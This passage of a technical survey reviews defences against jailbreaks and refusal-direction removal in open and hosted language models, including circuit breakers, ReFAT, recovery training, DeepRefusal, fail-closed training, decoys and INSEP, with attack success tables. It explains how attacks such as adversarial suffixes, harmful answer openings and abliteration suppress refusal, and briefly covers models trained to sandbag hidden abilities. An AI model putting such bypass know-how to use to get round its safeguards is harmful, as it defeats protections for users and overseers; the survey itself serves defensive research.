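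The most favourable recent evidence comes from a different problem. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studies models trained to hide an ability unless the user supplies a password. It tests whether someone without the password can recover the ability, for example by shifting the model's activations towards those of an unlocked model. On an ordinary locked model, this shift recovered 99% of the hidden performance. After representation rerouting, it recovered −11%, meaning the model did slightly worse than before. Fine-tuning and the other methods in the comparison recovered no more than 19%.

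This fits how rerouting works. A fixed shift can succeed if the locked and unlocked states differ in a consistent direction, and rerouting breaks up that difference. But the result comes from four training runs of one kind of test model, and the paper claims only that rerouting defeats the interventions it tried. It notes that embedding attacks designed for each input do break circuit breakers. Its tests also show that a measurement can easily overstate how much of a hidden ability has been recovered. A multiple-choice test reads a single token, while rerouting mainly disrupts longer text, so the ability can look recovered when the model still can't write a coherent answer.

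Circuit breakers therefore seem to make many attacks that use a standard method or a fixed edit harder. They add little protection against an attacker who adapts to them or simply holds a longer conversation. The added difficulty could still be worthwhile for a company with other safeguards, such as monitoring accounts for repeated attempts.

### Use in released models

Gray Swan, the company where Zou and several colleagues did this work, built a version of Llama-3-8B called Cygnet that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. In the original paper's tests, attacks on Cygnet had an average success rate of 0.8%, and only the embedding attack succeeded at all. A participant in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* later reported that one person jailbroke it in three hours, which doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

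Researchers have also released open-weight models with circuit breakers for others to study. The model page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists a version that combines circuit breakers with another form of safety training. The project mainly defends a model by removing dangerous material from its training data, so that the model never learns it. This fails if a user supplies the dangerous information in the prompt, but O'Brien reports in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that methods based on circuit breaking can help in that case. Circuit breakers are one layer of defence among several here, a more modest role than the original paper proposed.

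There is little evidence of commercial use. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), a risk-management plan published that February, listed circuit breakers among the safeguards the company might use for its Grok models, and described them as a use of representation engineering. xAI (2025) omitted them from the revised framework it published in August, which listed only safety training, system prompts, and filters on inputs and outputs. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June 2026 lists the same three kinds of safeguard. The company did not explain the change, and the draft never said that Grok had circuit breakers. Other developers may use them without saying so.

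## Does training against the explained weakness make models more robust?

Circuit breakers disrupt harmful text and don't use the refusal direction. Other researchers have used explanations more directly, by reproducing the explained failure during training and teaching the model to refuse anyway. This is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model under attack so that it learns to resist. The clearest case is ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), which Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. It passes the lineage test easily, because it removes the refusal direction during training and could not run without that direction.

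### Do jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction?

Arditi and colleagues had watched one adversarial suffix suppress the direction in one small model. Yu and colleagues tried four kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B: adversarial suffixes (GCG), prompts refined by another model (PAIR), evolved prompts (AutoDAN), and a fixed set of templates written by people. They applied each attack to 400 harmful requests and kept the $n$ prompts that succeeded. Then they measured how far the attack $A$ had moved the activations on average:

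$$s_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big(a(A(x)) - a(x)\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for the plain request and $a(A(x))$ is the activation for the same request under attack. In all three models, every attack moved the activations in roughly the opposite direction to refusal. The cosine similarity was well above that of a comparison direction, the difference in means between two arbitrary groups of the requests.

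To test whether this movement matters, they reran the successful attacks with the activation along the refusal direction set back to its average for the original harmful requests. In the two-dimensional example, where harmful requests average 3 on the first number, an attack might lower that number to 1.1, and the restoration would return it to 3 without changing the second number. Restoring the direction sharply reduced the success of all four attacks. The models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than one point, so the attacks did not fail because the models were damaged.

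The restoration result is weaker evidence than it looks because restoring the direction, like subtracting a jailbreak vector, pushes the model towards refusal, which could stop an attack that worked in some other way. Yu and colleagues also didn't add a random vector of the same size as a control. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, later ran that control on a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training. An attack that disguises the wording of a request succeeded 82% of the time and cut the activation along the refusal direction by 96%. Restoring the direction reduced the success rate to zero, while a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. The effect therefore depends on the direction itself, at least for that attack and model. He and colleagues' results for suffixes suggest that attacks may disturb other things too.

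Yu and colleagues also justify the training by arguing that removing the direction approximates the worst disturbance an attacker could cause inside the model. Their evidence is that the direction, taken from the last few layers, changed the model's preference between refusing and complying more than nearly all of 99 random vectors did. This is a weak test, because most random vectors are almost perpendicular to anything the model uses and have very little effect. A fairer test would have compared the direction with a vector found by search.

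### Training a model to refuse without the direction

The training data consists of 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations, and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. On harmful requests, the team removes the refusal direction half of the time from the activations in roughly the last three quarters of the layers. The model must then produce the refusal from whatever is left. On harmless requests, they leave the activations alone and train the model to answer as usual. With $H$ for the normal activations, $\tilde{H}$ for the activations without the direction, and $p$ for the chance of removing it, the loss is

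$$L = -\,p\,\log f(y \mid x, \tilde{H}) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log f(y \mid x, H) \;-\; \log f(y_u \mid x_u, H_u)$$

where $f$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $y$ is the refusal for harmful request $x$, and the last term covers a harmless request $x_u$ and its helpful answer $y_u$.

The refusal direction changes as training updates the model's weights, so the team recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs normally, with the refusal direction left in place.

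Latent adversarial training, the closest alternative to ReFAT, needs no theory of refusal. It adds a disturbance to the residual stream and uses gradients to adjust it to make a harmful answer as likely as possible. It then trains the model to refuse despite the disturbance. This search is slow because each update of the weights takes 11 forward passes (running the model on the text) and 11 backward passes (computing how each number should change). ReFAT takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, about a tenth of the computation, because its disturbance is known in advance from the explanation of refusal. R2D2, which runs the suffix attack itself during training, takes 2,566 forward passes.

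### What ReFAT gained

The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, averaged over three automated judges. Continuous adversarial training resembles latent adversarial training but perturbs the input embeddings.

| Training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.07% | 7.13% | 53.3% |
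| More refusal examples | 4.91% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.45% | 7.22% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 4.77% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.30% | 6.27% | 43.9% |
| Continuous adversarial | 7.39% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.77% | 7.98% | 36.5% |
| Latent adversarial | 3.25% | 9.06% | 20.7% | 0.10% | 6.27% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 7.60% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.85% | 5.54% | 10.4% |

ReFAT's largest advantage is in the last column, where it cut the success rate from 53.3% to 10.4%. But that attack is nearly the same as the disturbance it trained on. The four attacks that change only the input are a better test of whether the protection extends to other attacks. Their average success rate was about 17% without added training, 9% with latent adversarial training and 8% with ReFAT. Latent adversarial training did better against suffixes, and ReFAT did better against PAIR. So on this model, using the explanation saved a great deal of computing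 but gave little more protection against ordinary jailbreaks than latent adversarial training's blind search. It added more on Mistral-7B, where the same average fell from 71% to 18% with ReFAT and to 27% with each of the two rival methods tested.

Neither comparison is quite fair. Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT's settings on a small sample but used the published settings for the other methods, although they report that changing those settings often made the other methods perform much worse. For latent adversarial training, they tested a model that another team had released instead of training one on their own data.

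ReFAT had little effect on the models' usefulness. Llama's compliance with harmless but dangerous-sounding requests went from 97.2% to 97.6%, and Mistral's fell from 92.4% to 88.4%.

The input attacks were standard ones at their default settings, except that an open model replaced GPT-4 as the attacker in PAIR. Some worked less well on undefended Llama than plain requests did. The model gave harmful answers to 10.4% of plain requests, 7.13% of requests in human-written templates and 2.07% of requests evolved by AutoDAN, so a low score on those two attacks is poor evidence of robustness.

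Yu and colleagues also looked at suffixes that still worked against the ReFAT version of Llama. These often pushed the model into answering in Italian or slangy English. They had computed the direction from ordinary English instructions, so the training may not have affected whatever supports refusal in other languages and registers. They suggest using a more varied set of requests. They gave examples of the failure but didn't measure how common it is.

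### Safety training that covers only the first few words

Another explanation that led to a fix concerns the model's answer rather than its activations. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

Refusals begin in a uniform way. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the base model's answers were started with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

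To see whether developers had in effect done this, the team fed harmful answers to a chat model and its base model, one token at a time. At each position $k$ they measured how much the two models' predictions differed:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and the KL divergence is zero when the two models have identical next-token probabilities. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

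This leaves a gap because some interfaces let an attacker supply the beginning of an answer. Suppose a chat model begins a harmful answer with a probability of 0.001 but, having begun, continues with a probability of 0.9. The chance of a complete harmful answer is only 0.0009, but it rises to 0.9 if an attacker supplies the beginning. In the team's tests, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of one were already in place, and 57.0% with 40 tokens.

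Qi and colleagues also explain how training produces this gap. People who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the examples never include that pattern. Training that rewards the model's own answers leaves the same gap, because once the model opens with a refusal almost every time, it rarely produces the harmful continuations that the training would penalise.

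To fix this, they trained Llama-2-7B further on 256 of the missing examples. Each one contains a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. Half of the time, they left out the harmful answer, so the refusal directly followed the request. They also mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Before | After recovery training |
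|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, the same benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training nearly fixed the weakness it targeted but helped less against suffixes. Attackers usually choose a suffix because it makes an agreeable opening likely, which is why Qi and colleagues argue that suffixes exploit shallow alignment. If suffixes worked only this way, a model that can recover from a harmful opening should resist them about as well as it resists harmful openings. It resisted them less well, perhaps because the suffix stays in the prompt and keeps affecting the model after the answer has begun.

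The same explanation suggested a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and it changed the first tokens most. The team therefore made those tokens harder to change. In their method, each token's influence on the training is multiplied by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)$$

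where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and a larger $\beta_t$ means a tighter limit. At the start, the two models agree, so $\Delta_t$ is 0 and the weight is 1. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token about 20 times likelier, so that $\Delta_t$ is −3. For the second to fifth tokens, where $\beta_t$ is 2, the weight falls to about 0.005 and learning almost stops. For later tokens, where $\beta_t$ is 0.1, it is still about 0.85.

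With this limit, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with 88.9% after standard fine-tuning. Models still learned most harmless tasks about as well, although Llama scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% in school mathematics. The defence works only where the developer controls the training, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the standard method.

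Researchers still accept the diagnosis that alignment is shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, calls this a known property of current models, but does not try to make alignment deeper. It keeps the safety decision early in the response and has the model assess the request before deciding, so the outcome no longer depends on a refusal phrase.

### Combining the two explanations

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, built a defence called DeepRefusal from both explanations. They train a model to refuse after a harmful opening of 20 to 25 tokens, and they remove the refusal direction while it does so. Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal uses one direction computed before training starts, because the team found that a direction recomputed along the way was unstable. For each layer and each token position, chance decides whether to remove it:

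$$x' = x - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\; \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} x$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. When $p$ is 0.5, the model loses the direction at about a quarter of the layer-token pairs.

On Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal cut the success rate of ablation from 92.5% to 0.2% and of harmful openings from 86.8% to 0.4%. It also cut the success rate of an attack that hides requests in computer code from 87.1% to 0.2%, although the training included nothing like it. Results were less consistent on other models, with the code attack still succeeding 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B and ablation 36.9% of the time on Llama-2-7B.

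The most informative experiment leaves out one half of the training at a time. All three versions below are of Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Direction removed | Harmful opening | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful openings only | 77.7% | 3.0% | 50.0% |
| Ablation only | 0.0% | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Each half protected the model against the weakness it simulated and left the other weakness open. Shallow alignment and reliance on one direction are therefore separate problems, at least in this model. Suffixes seem to exploit both, since neither half alone stopped them. However, part of the combination's benefit came from undoing harm caused by the extra training. Suffixes succeeded 24% of the time on the original model, and further refusal training without either addition raised that rate to 62%.

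The protection costs some usefulness, and the cost depends on how often the training removes the direction:

| Probability $p$ | Direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Protection against ablation appears suddenly between 0.3 and 0.5. Below that range, the direction presumably remains in enough places for the model to keep relying on it. Above it, refusals of harmless requests increase quickly. At the chosen setting, Llama-3-8B's conversation score also fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

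Xie and colleagues tested their defense more thoroughly than Yu and colleagues tested theirs. They recomputed the direction on the defended model and also tried directions found in other ways, including from the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues described. None of these attacks succeeded more than 1.3% of the time on Llama-3-8B. The defense also reduced the success rate of harmful requests translated into five languages, including Tamil and Marathi, from between 20% and 29% to below 1%. This result is encouraging given ReFAT's trouble with Italian, but translation is an easier test, because nobody had searched for a suffix that would push the model into another language.

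### Several routes to refusal

Removing one direction usually stops a model from refusing, even though many directions can cause refusal. Coalson and Hong call this fail-open, because harmful requests get through when one part fails. They want models to be fail-closed, meaning that the models still refuse when some of the parts that cause refusal fail.

Their training runs for ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, remove it together with all the directions from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without any of them. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the removal is

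$$x' = x - Q\,Q^{\top} x$$

Removing one direction is ordinary ablation. After ten rounds, a model with 4,096-dimensional activations has lost ten dimensions and can use only the other 4,086 to produce refusals.

Removing the earlier directions in each round, as well as the newest, is essential. With all ten directions removed, the finished Llama-3-8B model still gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests. A comparison model, trained by removing only the newest direction in each round, gave harmful answers to 97% when its directions were removed. It had also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but it relied on them to refuse. The fail-closed model's redundancy is real by this measure, though not fully explained. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that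 no single direction captures.

Across five models and six jailbreaks, attacks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time against the fail-closed method, 3.3% against DeepRefusal and 11.1% against recovery training. The average for latent adversarial training was 2.1%, and its difference from the fail-closed method was just short of statistical significance. Here too, a method that uses no explanation of refusal came close to the best one that does. The two methods differed more clearly in over-refusal. The fail-closed models answered about 80% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 61% for latent adversarial training and 92% for the original models. Each fail-closed update also takes about a fifth of the compute of one in latent adversarial training, although ten rounds of training offset some of that saving.

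Harmful openings remain a weakness because the training does not include them. They succeeded at least 83.5% of the time on the fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B, but at most 5.5% on three of the other four models.

### Have attackers adapted?

No outside team seems to have published an adaptive test of ReFAT, recovery training, DeepRefusal or fail-closed training. Nasr and colleagues, who broke circuit breakers, tested none of them. None of the four therefore counts as a durable fix. Some weaker tests exist, and some of the results are not reassuring.

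ReFAT is the hardest to assess. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. Xie and colleagues tested a version of DeepRefusal that, like ReFAT, recomputes the direction during training, and ablation succeeded against it 75.8% of the time. But that version was not ReFAT itself, and it also did badly against harmful openings, so it may have differed from DeepRefusal in more than the choice of direction. Brugere and colleagues retrained ReFAT for a benchmark of attacks on open weights that let the attacker choose the best layer. It scored worse on average than no defence.

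Three teams have tested ablation on defended versions of Llama-3-8B, and their results differ widely:

| Training | Yu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Coalson and Hong, difference in means | Coalson and Hong, optimised direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.3% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Latent adversarial | 45.0% | 91.0% | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| Recovery examples | not tested | 77.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
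| ReFAT | 10.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| DeepRefusal | not tested | 0.2% | 16.0% | 37.5% |
| Fail-closed | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 17.0% |

DeepRefusal looks almost perfect in its developers' test and much weaker in another team's. On Llama-2-7B, however, it looks weaker in the developers' test, where the attack succeeded 36.9% of the time, than in Coalson and Hong's, where it succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. The teams used different requests, judges and versions of the attack, and some retrained the defences, so a single figure for any of these methods deserves little trust. Recovery training did surprisingly well in Coalson and Hong's test, but their version of the model answered only 26% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, which would make almost any attack look weak.

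*Fool's Gold* endorses the criticism that durability tests mislead unless the attacker derives the attack afresh from the defended model. Coalson and Hong partly met that standard by running the suffix, PAIR and AutoDAN searches directly against every defended model. On Gemma 2 9B, PAIR succeeded 32% of the time against the original model, 26% against DeepRefusal and 3% against their own method. But these were standard searches, and nobody designed one to suppress all of the fail-closed model's refusal directions together, which is the obvious way to attack it.

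Attackers also do better when they try repeatedly. When Coalson and Hong sampled up to 7,200 random variations of each request, at least one worked for 14% of requests on the fail-closed Llama-2-7B and 12% on the fail-closed Gemma 2 2B, compared with 98% and 82% on the original models. Their main comparison covered models with no more than 14 billion parameters, and they left out models trained to reason before answering, which may refuse differently.

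## Can the explanation protect models whose weights are public?

The developer of an open-weight model has one chance to protect it, because the whole defence has to be in the weights before release. Attackers can then try as many edits as they like, keep whichever works best and share the result. They can also read the paper that describes the defence, so Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, assume that the attacker knows which defence was used.

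The defence also has to be in the first version that anyone can download because, as Truong (2026) points out in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, an attacker who has the unprotected weights can edit those instead. None of these defences can therefore help models that are already public.

Even so, the refusal direction gives defenders something specific to work on. Removing it from the weights works only if refusal depends heavily on that direction and the attacker can measure it accurately. Some defences make refusal depend less on the direction, while others make the attacker's measurement less accurate.

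### Longer refusals

Most refusals are short and begin much the same way. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction, and that longer, more varied refusals would spread it out. They trained three small models on 4,289 harmful requests, each answered with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions to keep the models useful.

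To attack each model, they tried every candidate direction and chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Ordinary, before removal | Ordinary, after removal | Extended refusal, before removal | Extended refusal, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
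| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

Removal lowered the ordinary models' refusal rates by about 80 percentage points and the retrained models' by no more than about 9. Retraining lowered scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by about one point. Removal then did more damage to the retrained models' other abilities than to those of the ordinary models. The retrained Llama-2-7B, for example, lost another 4.6 points on MMLU, and only 89% of its answers were coherent. We would expect this if refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities.

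But the refusal rates may be overstated. The judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, and the training taught the models to open with a harmless overview. A model that no longer refused but still wrote the overview could therefore be classified as safe. Abu Shairah and colleagues checked that the answers were coherent, but not that they addressed the request. They also tested only one kind of attack, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

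### Training through the removal

Other developers had already tried to protect open weights against fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two such methods, TAR and SEAM, against attackers who don't fine-tune. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

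Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B made it answer 97% of HarmBench requests with no defence, 93% with SEAM and 33% with TAR. But TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68% to 47% before any attack. These success rates assume a persistent attacker, because the team made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as broken if any version answered it. Against the two defended models, though, ten versions chosen on practice requests achieved on average 85% of the success rate of all 96.

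Kuo and colleagues then developed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which attacks the model during its own training. At each step, ART removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model and measures how improbable the copy finds a harmful answer $y^-$. It adjusts the original to reduce the loss

$$L = -\log\big(\text{CE}(y^-) + \varepsilon\big)$$

where the cross-entropy CE is higher when the harmful answer is less probable, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Raising the cross-entropy from 1 to 10 lowers the loss by about 2.3, but raising it from 10 to 20 lowers it by only another 0.7, so the training has little reason to push the model to extremes. ReFAT also trains through removal, but it rewards the model for writing a refusal, whereas ART penalises the harmful answer.

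The team compared the defences on Llama-3.1-8B using BeaverTails, another collection of harmful requests:

| Defence | Attack success, direction removed | Attack success, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 76.6% |
| TAR | 83.0% | 50.4% |
| ART | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| TAR and ART | 67.0% | 43.0% |

ART helped against the attack it simulated but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, but removal still succeeded on 67% of requests. On the much smaller Gemma-3-1B, ART cut the success rate of removal from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from 0%.

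The figures for TAR need some caution because they evidently depend a great deal on the experimental set-up. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with the same base model but a different set-up, removal succeeded against TAR on only 26% of BeaverTails requests.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that suppressing the weak points in a model's refusal mechanism is not enough, because the harmful knowledge stays in the weights, where an attacker can extract it. They would prefer defences that remove that knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of training data follows the same reasoning.

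### False directions

An attacker finds the refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. A defender who knows this can make the comparison yield the wrong direction. The published explanation helps defenders in this respect because they can learn from it what attackers are likely to measure.

In an ordinary model, some weight matrices write the refusal signal into the residual stream and later ones read it. Truong hides the direction by editing both. The writing matrices now replace the signal with a small random vector, called an alias, and the reading matrices respond to the alias as they would to the original signal. The model should behave as before, but an attacker looking at the residual stream sees much less of the signal.

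Truong measured the result with a refusal score, which is higher when the model refuses more. Scores ranged from about −18 to +10 across the models tested. On Llama-3-8B, removal lowered the undefended model's score from 10.03 to 5.69. The model with aliases ended at 7.85, only 2.16 points higher. The gain on Gemma-2-9B was much larger, at 14.70 points, but removal still lowered the score from 7.20 to −1.31. The aliases also cut Gemma's score in school mathematics from 56% to 34%.

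It is hard to say how much protection these points represent. The paper also reports how often the models gave harmful answers, but these rates seem to have been measured before removal, since even undefended models gave harmful answers to only 2% of requests. Truong tested one attack and acknowledged that a more sophisticated search might find the hidden signal.

Muhamed and colleagues leave the real signal in place and repurpose a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests also trigger a decoy, a larger signal at right angles to the refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, harmful requests averaged $(3,1)$ and harmless ones $(1,1)$, so the difference in means was $(2,0)$. If a decoy adds 10 to the second number on harmful requests, the difference becomes $(2,10)$, which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the true refusal direction.

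The team proved a limit on how far the attacker's estimate can overlap with refusal. For an attacker who removes one direction, it is

$$\text{overlap} \leq \frac{\rho_R}{\sigma - \rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the decoy, $\rho$ is the strength of everything else in the attacker's comparison, and $\rho_R$ is the part of that remainder that concerns refusal. In the example, $\sigma$ is 10 and both of the others are 2, so the overlap can't exceed 0.25. A decoy of strength 42 would lower the limit to 0.05. The limit applies to a single measurement, and an attacker who measures again after each removal is working with a different model each time. It also concerns the angle between directions, so whether the model still refuses is a matter for experiment.

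The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. The "program" is a free tool that automates removal, and the adaptive attack re-estimates the direction up to eight times. RepBend, like circuit breakers, is a trained defence that reshapes the model's activations.

| Defence | Standard removal | Program | Adaptive attack, worst case | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not given | 94.8% |
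| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

All four defences look nearly perfect against standard removal, yet the adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against each of them. The decoy result in that column is for a version with more varied decoys, which the team designed to resist repeated removal. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern with other kinds of defence. The results also include an outside adaptive test of ReFAT, which ReFAT failed.

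Adapting the attack does leave the attacker with a model that is worse at conversation. After eight rounds, the decoy model scored 5.82 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.89 for the original model before any attack. The defence is also quick to apply, since one optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained alternatives. The protection came from optimising the decoys against a simulated attack. When the decoys pointed in random directions, standard removal still succeeded 72.3% of the time.

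Truong found that circuit breakers gave no protection on the same model, but Muhamed and colleagues found that circuit breakers stopped standard removal almost completely. The results probably differ because Truong measured refusals, and circuit breakers can prevent harm by garbling the answer without making the model refuse more often.

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes another way to falsify the measurement. The defence adds a misleading signal, the bait, at a layer where an attacker would measure, and repairs the activations at the next layer. Training keeps the two parts separate, because otherwise the repairing part would learn to erase the bait. In tests on four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the automated program tried 200 edits, and the team selected the most damaging one that left ordinary behaviour nearly unchanged. The average refusal rate after that edit was 16.25%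 without the defence and 71.75% with it. The program used its default method to measure the direction, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the bait and changes the measurement.

### Making the two kinds of request overlap

Brugere and colleagues developed INSEP, which tries to leave the attacker with nothing useful to measure. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests have similar activations along the refusal direction, while the model continues to treat them differently. Let $p$ be an activation's position along that direction. The separability of harmful requests $U$ and harmless requests $S$ at layer $l$ is

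$$d_l = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\text{Var}_U[p] + \text{Var}_S[p]}$$

Separability is the squared distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the sum of their variances. Suppose harmful requests average 3 and harmless ones average 1, each with a variance of 0.5. The separability is then $2^2/1 = 4$. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9 without changing the variances, it falls to $0.2^2/1 = 0.04$, and the two groups overlap almost completely.

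Training can't change the separability just by scaling down all the activations. Halving every number in the first case would give averages of 1.5 and 0.5 and variances of 0.125, and the separability would still be 4.

At each training step, INSEP draws 128 requests of each kind, picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, and adjusts the model to make those harder to tell apart. These are the hardest cases to defend, and training on them matters because an attacker can choose their own examples. Three other parts of the loss train the model to keep refusing what it refused before, keep answering what it answered before, and refuse even when its answer begins with an agreeable phrase.

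On new requests to Llama-3.2-1B, the direction an attacker would compute originally ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, it did so 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing. A different direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but removing it hardly produced any harmful answers either. Brugere and colleagues conclude that this second direction tracks what a request is about and has little to do with the decision to refuse. It already separates the groups in the first layer of the original model, before that decision could have been made. A defender can therefore leave the two groups separable, provided that refusal no longer depends on the direction an attacker would remove.

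An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B shows how much the explanation contributed. The team gave each version of the model a combined score for safety and usefulness, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.47 and the full method 0.88. Without the separability loss and the selection of hard cases, which are both based on the refusal direction, the method scored 0.69. So a little under half of the improvement came from those two parts, and the rest came from training on ordinary examples of good behaviour.

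### Scoring broken models as failures

Brugere and colleagues also ran the largest comparison of these defences so far, covering seven defences, five attacks and eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the model's weights, and the fifth supplies the beginning of the model's answer. The team trained each defence three times on each model, using the defence's published settings, and repeated most of the attacks with three different samples of requests. In most of the weight-editing attacks, the attacker could also choose the layer that worked best.

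A classifier scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1. Harm alone would be misleading, because a model that produces gibberish, dodges every question or refuses everything gets a very good score. When asked for help with a controversial blog headline, for instance, one model trained with ART replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant. The team therefore also measured coherence (whether the answer is well-formed text), directness (whether it addresses the question) and over-refusal, and combined them:

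$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\, \text{directness},\, 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\left(1,\, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right)$$

Taking the minimum in the middle prevents a strength in one area from offsetting a failure in another. For example, after latent adversarial training on Llama-3.2-1B, average harm was only 0.003, which would give the defence 0.997 on harm alone. But the model refused about 87% of harmless requests and kept only two thirds of its MMLU score, so its combined score was 0.09.

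The table gives averages across the eight models, or seven for the aliases. The worst-case score counts only the most harmful of the five attacks on each model. Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence | Average harm | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
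| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

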